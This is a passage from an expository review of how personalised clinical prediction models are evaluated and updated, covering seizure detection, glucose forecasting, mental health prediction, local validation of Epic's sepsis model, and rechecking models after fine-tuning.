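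The result for seizure detection is stronger. Goldblum and colleagues began with detectors trained on other patients and fine-tuned them as often as every three hours, using the times when a patient pressed an alarm button. They then tested each version on later recordings. Patients had about seven fewer false alarms a day, and the detectors caught as many seizures as before, even though only about half of the button presses matched a seizure. The typical stay was under five days, so the study can't show whether the benefit would last for months at home.

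For six patients, the team instead used answers given through a phone app. False alarms fell by a similar amount, but these patients confirmed hardly any of their real seizures, so the labels were mostly rejections of false alarms. Training on such labels could make a detector miss seizures, so anyone using this method needs to monitor sensitivity as well as false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare their personal models with one trained on other people, so their study shows how quickly personal models improve but not whether they are needed. It may also exaggerate the value of a longer history. The study tested all the models on the same final days, but the one-day model was trained on the first day of the recording, about three weeks earlier. Some of its extra error could come from the age of its data rather than the amount.

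Personalising a few parameters may give most of the benefit. In Zhang and colleagues' data, estimates of a person's usual glucose level were more stable than estimates of how strongly they responded to insulin or food. *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (2026) used equations for how the body regulates glucose. Fitting six parameters to each person cut the error of one-hour-ahead forecasts from 88 to 38 mg/dL, and fitting eight cut it only slightly further. However, the comparison was with a set of standard parameters, which is easier to improve on than a general model trained to forecast.

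Studies in this area often compare personal models with weak baselines. In *Personalized vs. population-based speech models for multi-dimensional mental health prediction*, a hybrid of general and personal models had the lowest error for depression scores, 6.95, followed by personal models at 7.69 and general ones at 8.56. But all the general models did worse than predicting the average score for everyone. A personal model should therefore also have to beat simple rules, such as predicting the person's own average or repeating their last reading.

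Researchers should also calculate the score separately for each person. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives*, models trained on a group of adolescents explained 11% to 38% of the variation in negative emotions in the pooled data, but performed considerably worse when scored on each adolescent separately. A model can do well on pooled data by learning who is usually unhappy, without detecting when anyone's mood changes. Personal models can have a similar weakness. In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, personal models had the lowest error overall but did worse than predicting the mean in some test folds.

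### Recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, and keep testing it afterwards. The procedure is:

1. Test the model on the hospital's past records, if it has them.
2. Run it in silent mode, where it makes predictions for current patients but doctors don't see them.
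3. Compare the predictions with what happened, and recalibrate or fine-tune the model if necessary.
4. Test the adapted model on patients who arrived after those used to adapt it.
5. Start using it, and repeat the test regularly.

Step 4 is not part of their outline, but without it the hospital would be judging the model on its own training data.

The two basic reasons to retest a model are a new site and the passing of time. Others are a change in a laboratory analyser, a treatment guideline, the way staff record diagnoses, the software version or the mix of patients. A hospital may also need to retest if the model's predictions stop matching its results. Suppose a model predicts 50 cases of sepsis in a month and there are 30. If the predictions were right, the number of cases would vary with a standard deviation of about 7 (√50), so a shortfall of 20 is unlikely to be chance. But a hospital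 that checks every month at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), so it should set a stricter limit or wait for a second bad month.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, show why local testing is worthwhile. They studied a model made by Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, in 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Each health system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, but the AUC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so the first would have missed many more cases using the second's threshold.

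The older version of Epic's model, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Fine-tuning may have helped, but the new version also used a different kind of model, and nobody tested it without fine-tuning. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models did worse and varied more in hospitals than in the company's own figures.

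Youssef and colleagues are right that a hospital needs its own results, but local tests can't fully replace external ones. A small hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year could use a year's data to measure a sensitivity of 60% only to within about 21 percentage points. Until a hospital has local data, results from many other hospitals are its best guide to which model to try. Once doctors act on a model's alerts, later tests are harder to interpret than the silent test.

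### Every update makes a new model

Fine-tuning a model f(D, s, x) changes the training data D and often the seed s. Earlier results on stability, repeat measurements and performance elsewhere were obtained with the original model and may not hold for the fine-tuned one.

How much a hospital has to recheck depends on the update. After recalibration, the AUC carries over, but the old threshold no longer selects the same patients. A recalibration slope of 0.5 halves both the day-to-day variation in a patient's log odds and the differences between patients. After fine-tuning, the hospital has to repeat all the checks: retraining with other seeds and resampled patients, comparing two measurements of the same person, and testing on later patients. It should also keep a fixed set of older cases to detect forgetting, and the previous version in case the new one is worse.

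Another team can reproduce an updated model only if the hospital records the data and settings used to produce each version. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study used the same product, but after fine-tuning they were running four different models.

When a model is updated often, nobody can check every version by hand. With an update every three hours, a patient in Goldblum and colleagues' study could have had nearly 40 detectors in five days. So researchers have to test the updating procedure itself, by running it from the start on new patients and scoring each version only on data recorded after its last update.
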